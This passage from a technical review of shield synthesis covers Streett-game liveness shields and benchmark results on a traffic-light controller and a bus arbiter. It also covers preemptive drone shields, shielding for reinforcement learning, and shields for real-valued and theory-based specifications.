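This pattern continues forever. The shield deviates only in steps where the arbiter makes an error, and its outputs always obey the safety rule. But it makes the same choice each time, so resource 1 is never granted. Alternating between the two resources would be just as safe and would preserve both liveness properties.

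To find such a strategy, the 2017 article uses a Streett game. The winning condition consists of pairs of state sets $(E_i, F_i)$. If a play visits $E_i$ infinitely often, it must also visit $F_i$ infinitely often. The shield has to satisfy two pairs at once:

$$(\mathsf{GF}\,E_1 \rightarrow \mathsf{GF}\,F_1) \wedge (\mathsf{GF}\,E_2 \rightarrow \mathsf{GF}\,F_2).$$

The first pair concerns recovery. $E_1$ contains every state, so its condition always holds. $F_1$ contains the states outside a recovery phase, and the shield must therefore return to them infinitely often, as in the Büchi game.

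The second pair concerns liveness. The algorithm runs two copies of the automata for the liveness properties, one reading the design's outputs and the other reading the shield's. If the design's outputs satisfy all the liveness properties, the shield's outputs must too. A counter checks off the properties one after another, which reduces them to a single pair.

Whenever the arbiter grants both resources, the design's copy registers a grant of each. A shield that always chose resource 2 would satisfy the first pair but fail the second, and so lose the game. A winning shield needs some memory of its earlier choices, and Streett games allow strategies with finite memory.

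The article's definition requires the shield to preserve each liveness property that the design satisfies. The construction guarantees slightly less, because the second pair applies only if the design satisfies every liveness property. If the arbiter never granted resource 2, for example, the shield could withhold resource 1 as well. The article reports no experiments with liveness-preserving shields.

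*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield for learned controllers that blocks any action after which the environment could make a required event impossible. As long as the environment behaves as assumed, the controller can always still bring the event about, but the shield does not force it to.

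Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, do enforce liveness, but their shield intervenes before any violation has become unavoidable. It works with controllers that choose actions at random according to learned probabilities. The shield shifts these probabilities towards actions that make progress on the liveness property, and a tunable parameter sets the strength of the shift. A robot can thus follow its learned behaviour closely while its battery is full, and be steered more strongly towards the charging station as the battery runs down.

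## How well did shields work in tests, and how did the method reach learning systems?

In 2015, Bloem and colleagues wrote a prototype in Python and ran the first, small tests on a traffic-light controller, a bus arbiter and ten common LTL patterns. They recorded synthesis times and shield sizes, and planted bugs in the controller and the arbiter to see how the shields responded.

### Shields on faulty hardware

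The traffic-light test used the crossing of a highway and a farm road, with all three of its rules. The tool produced a 1-stabilizing shield in a fraction of a second. After a standard optimization program simplified the circuit, it had 41 logic gates and 5 latches, which store one bit each. Two latches would be enough, because the shield has to distinguish only three situations. A shield for only the two rules that concern a single step needed three gates and no latches.

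The controller came from the manual of VIS, a model-checking tool. Bloem and colleagues added two bugs that ordinary testing could easily miss. If the last car left the farm road at one particular moment, the controller switched the highway light to green without first showing red on both roads. When an emergency vehicle approached, the controller turned only the highway light red. In a run of 15 steps, each bug caused one wrong output. The shield replaced each wrong output with red on both roads and left the other 13 outputs unchanged.

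The arbiter test went less smoothly. The rule was that once a locked burst of four transfers starts on the AMBA bus, no other access may start until the burst ends. The burst can end only after a "ready" bit has been 1 in four steps. The planted bug made the arbiter count the step where a burst starts as if the bit were 1, even when it was 0.

| Step | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
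| Ready bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ready steps left, true count | idle | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | idle | idle | idle | idle |
| Ready steps left, arbiter's count | idle | 3 | 2 | 1 | idle | 3 | 2 | 1 | idle |
| Arbiter starts an access | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Shield lets an access start | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

At step 7, the arbiter starts a new burst one step too early, and the shield blocks it, which is the shield's only deviation. But the arbiter gets no signal that the burst was blocked, so it counts through the burst anyway and leaves the free bus unused in steps 8 to 10. If the arbiter also treats the request as served, the component that asked for the burst never gets it.

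Those three steps don't count toward $k$, because the shield and the arbiter both output "no start". So $k$ limits how long the two outputs may differ, but the effects of a correction can last much longer. With a longer burst, the idle period would grow while $k$ stayed at 1, since the only legal correction would still be not to start.

### Time-outs and large shields

Bloem and colleagues also ran a stress test with combinations of the arbiter's numbered guarantees. Könighofer and colleagues returned to the same combinations in 2017, on the same type of computer. The table gives synthesis times in seconds for seven of the nine combinations:

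| Guarantees | States in the specification | Output signals | 2015 | 2017, with fail-safe mode | 2017, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1+2+3 | 12 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| 1+2+4 | 8 | 6 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 12 |
| 1+3+4 | 15 | 5 | 65 | 65 | 117 |
| 1+2+3+5 | 18 | 4 | 242 | 242 | 325 |
| 1+2+4+5 | 12 | 7 | over 3,600 | 45 | 66 |
| 2+3+4 | 17 | 6 | over 3,600 | 98 | 129 |
| 1+3+4+5 | 23 | 6 | over 3,600 | 432 | 786 |

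The 2017 article reports that the three combinations that timed out in 2015 have no $k$-stabilizing shield. The 2015 algorithm could not detect this, and the time-outs looked like a problem of size. The 2017 times in the last three rows are for admissible shields.

One of the three, 1+2+4+5, is the disputed case for which the 2016 burst-error study reported a $k$-stabilizing shield. Pandya and Wakankar reprint its synthesis time as 3,993 seconds. If that result is right, the 2015 run may have stopped only minutes too early to find a shield.

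The 2017 times with fail-safe mode match the 2015 times to the last digit wherever both exist, so the authors probably reused the old measurements. If so, comparing them with the last column mixes a change of algorithm with a change of mode. The article also lists, without explanation, a recovery of one step for guarantees 1+2+3 with fail-safe mode and five steps without it. Since a 1-stabilizing shield never enters fail-safe mode, removing the mode should not lengthen its recovery.

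The tests on LTL patterns show that the number of states in a specification says little about the size of its shield. One pattern requires an event within 256 steps. Its automaton has 259 states, but its shield needed only 134 gates and took 33 seconds to synthesize. Pattern 10 is

$$\mathsf{G}\big(q \wedge \neg r \rightarrow (\neg r\ \mathsf{U}\ (p \wedge \neg r))\big),$$

which means that whenever $q$ holds without $r$, $r$ must stay false until $p$ occurs. The tests added a deadline for $p$:

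| Deadline in steps | States in the specification | Synthesis time in seconds | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14 | 5.4 | 2,901 |
| 14 | 16 | 38 | 6,020 |
| 16 | 18 | 377 | 13,140 |

Four extra steps made synthesis about 70 times slower. These shields have a fail-safe mode. Without it, the twelve-step shield needs about 17 times as many gates. Könighofer and colleagues explain that an error under this pattern leaves the violation monitor with many candidate states, while other patterns leave it with few.

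For the same pattern with a twelve-step deadline, Pandya and Wakankar's tool produced a shield with 14 states, while the $k$-stabilizing shield from the 2016 study had 753. Their tool minimizes automata aggressively, which suggests that the early shields were larger than the task required. However, the smaller shield has no fixed limit on recovery time, so the two do not give the same guarantee.

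### Comparing limits on deviation

Pandya and Wakankar also tested whether such limits make a practical difference. Their rule had one input, $r$, and two outputs. After $r$, the output $p$ must hold until the output $q$ occurs, and $q$ must occur within five steps. They synthesized shields with several limits on deviation, fed them random signals, and calculated how often each shield would leave the design's output unchanged in the long run:

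| Limit on deviation | No further minimization | Minimizing deviation in the current step | Minimizing it with ten steps of look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 83% | 86% |
| $k = 1$ | 71% | 83% | 86% |
| $k = 3$ | 60% | 83% | 86% |
| At most one deviation in any interval with at most one error | 75% | 83% | 86% |

A shield with a limit but no minimization may deviate as often as the limit allows, which is why $k = 3$ did worse than $k = 1$. Once the tool minimized deviation directly, all four limits produced the same shield. Pandya and Wakankar note that theory does not guarantee this, and they still recommend a strict limit for the worst case.

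This result is for one rule, and the random signals included the design's outputs. The test therefore simulated a design that acts at random, whereas shields are meant for designs that rarely make mistakes. The measure also has the same limitation as $k$, because it would count the arbiter's three idle steps as steps without deviation.

### Offering safe choices to a human operator

The arbiter lost time because it got no feedback when the shield changed its output. In the second part of the 2017 article, Könighofer and colleagues avoid this problem by placing the shield before the decision-maker. Their preemptive shield gives a drone operator a list of safe waypoints at every step, and the operator chooses one.

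If $q$ is the current state of the specification automaton, $x$ the current input and $A$ the set of all actions, the shield offers

$$\{a \in A \mid \delta(q,(x,a)) \in W\}.$$

The shield lists the actions that keep the play inside the winning region $W$. After the operator chooses one, the shield moves to the corresponding state and prepares the next list.

This shield needs only the winning region. Because the operator never makes a wrong choice, the shield has no output to correct and no intention to guess, so it can do without the deviation monitor, the Büchi game, and the violation monitor with its computationally demanding subset construction. The operator also always plans from the drone's real position, which prevents the endless chase that made $k$-stabilizing shields impossible for the drone. However, the decision-maker must be able to choose from a changing list, and a finished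 circuit usually can't.

Könighofer and colleagues connected the shield to a flight simulator. In their example, the drone is at waypoint 11 inside the restricted zone. Under the rule about connected waypoints, the operator can choose 3, 10, 11 or 12. If the drone has already spent two steps in the zone, it must leave, so the shield also disables 11 and 12.

An operator may want to know why an option has disappeared. The article therefore proposes explanatory shields, which give reasons in two stages:

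- **Unsafe core:** The shield looks for a smallest set of rules that makes the action unsafe by itself. For waypoint 12 in the example, the rule about the restricted zone is enough.
- **Counterstrategy:** The shield then shows how future inputs could force a violation after the action, whatever the operator does. Sometimes a single fixed sequence of inputs, called a countertrace, is enough. This is easier to follow, but it doesn't always exist and can be expensive to find, so the authors suggest a heuristic.

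Suppose a drone must reach a ground sensor within seven steps of an alarm. Flying to a waypoint eight steps from the sensor would be unsafe even if the sensor were silent, because an alarm could come in the next step. That alarm would be the countertrace. The unsafe core would contain the sensor rule and the rule that the drone can move only between connected waypoints, since a drone that could jump across the map would arrive in time. With two sensors, the most damaging alarm might depend on which way the operator flew, and the explanation would then need a full counterstrategy.

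The article describes the simulator display but reports no trial with operators, so it provides no evidence that people understand these explanations or make better decisions with them. It does report synthesis times, which can be set beside those of the admissible drone shields that Humphrey and colleagues had built for the same map:

| Rules | States in the specification | Admissible shield, seconds | Preemptive shield with unsafe cores, seconds |
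|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 12 | 0.01 |
| 1+2+3+4 | 23 | 28 | 0.92 |
| 1+2+3+5a | 100 | 307 | 12.48 |
| 1+6 | 115 | 690 | 1.6 |

Rule 5a covers one of the two ground sensors. The comparison is not exact, because the preemptive shields ran on a 4.0 GHz Xeon with 16 GB of memory, while the admissible ones ran on a 2.6 GHz Core i5 with 8 GB. The wording of rule 2 also changed slightly. But rules 1 and 6 have the same content in both papers, and faster hardware alone is unlikely to explain a ratio of more than 400.

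With four rules, the advantage falls to about 25 to 30 times. To find unsafe cores, the tool builds a shield for every subset of the rules, and the reported times include building all of these shields. The number of non-empty subsets grows from three with two rules to fifteen with four, so explanations could become the slowest part if an operator had to follow many rules.

### From operators to learning programs

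A learning program can take the operator's place. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually comes to prefer those that bring higher rewards. It may try dangerous actions as it learns, so it needs protection during training as well as afterwards. Humphrey and colleagues had already named protecting learning programs as a future use of shields, and the 2017 article ended with a similar suggestion.

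Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Four of the six authors had also worked on the 2017 article. The shield can either limit the learner's choices to safe actions beforehand or replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. In the second arrangement, the learner can also receive a penalty for an action that the shield replaced.

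They kept the safety automaton and the winning region, and still treated the decision-maker as a black box, so a shield remains valid while the learner changes. They no longer needed $k$, because a learner bases each action on the environment's current state, including any effects of earlier corrections. The shield therefore does not have to bring two diverging runs back together.

The 2018 work added an abstract model of the environment. The hardware shields had been designed on the assumption that the environment could supply any input at any time, which is too pessimistic for many control tasks. In one of the 2018 examples, a learner opens and closes a valve on a water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. If the water level could jump to any value in the next step, no action would be safe and the winning region would be empty. The model limits how fast the level can rise and fall,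 which lets the shield close the valve in time.

The model must include everything the real environment might do that affects safety, but the engineer does not need to know exact probabilities. The original guarantee held for every design and every sequence of inputs, while the new one holds for every learner but only in environments that behave as the model allows. If water can enter the tank faster than the engineer assumed, a correctly synthesized shield may close the valve too late.

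### Shields for real numbers

The original shields read and write bits, but water levels and speeds are numbers. One bit can represent a condition such as "the level is below 4", but this can fail when the shield makes a correction. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from an engine controller, where $\mu$ is the relative error in the ratio of air to fuel. One bit represents $|\mu| < 0.2$ and another represents $|\mu| < 0.02$. A shield that treats the bits as independent may make the first false and the second true, which no value of $\mu$ can satisfy.

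Their method adds two automata to the game. One marks combinations that can never occur in the shield's input, so the shield can ignore them. The other marks outputs that no real number can satisfy, so the shield must avoid them. To make a correction at runtime, the shield first predicts a value from the recent past. If that value breaks a constraint, a solver finds a value that satisfies all constraints and stays close to the recent average. This prevents sudden jumps that would satisfy the constraints but harm a machine.

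Wu and colleagues tested 13 sets of rules from seven applications, including the water tank, drones and blood glucose control. Synthesis took at most 1.15 seconds, and the shields computed each correction within half a millisecond. In a driving simulation, the shield kept a car stationary at an intersection when a planted fault triggered a command to accelerate into the path of another car.

In the engine test, the shield kept only the reported value of $\mu$ within its limits; it did not change the mixture in the engine. The authors acknowledge that its purpose was to protect other components that use the signal.

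Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2025), extended the idea to integers and other data types, with controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning as the main application. Their running example has an integer input $x$ and an integer output $y$:

- If $x < 10$, then $y$ must be greater than 9 in the next step.
- If $x \ge 10$, then $y$ must be at most $x$ in the same step.

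Suppose $x$ is 5 and then 10, and the controller outputs 11 when $x$ is 10. The first rule requires an output greater than 9 and the second requires an output of at most 10, so the shield must output 10. When several values are safe, the shield can choose the one closest to the controller's output.

The method translates the rules into ordinary LTL, adds constraints specifying which combinations of conditions are possible, and passes the result to an existing synthesis tool. Rodríguez and colleagues report that it takes an average of 0.157 milliseconds to produce an output on the 13 sets of rules from 2019, against 0.557 for the older method. The 0.557 figure appears to add the time for a successful prediction to the time for a solver's answer, but the 2019 paper lists these as alternative cases. They average about 0.27 and 0.29 milliseconds, so the real speedup is probably closer to twofold.

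Rodríguez and colleagues offer two ways to build the shield. One uses the winning region, as in the earlier work, and can accept any safe output if the translation keeps all of the environment's possible moves. The other uses a single synthesized controller, which is faster to compute. At each step, that controller picks one combination of true and false conditions, and the shield replaces any output that does not match it, even a safe one. They suggest this second version for critical tasks where the specification should take priority over the learned behaviour. It enforces the rules, but it would not count as a shield under the 2017 definition, which forbids changing any output before the first wrong one.
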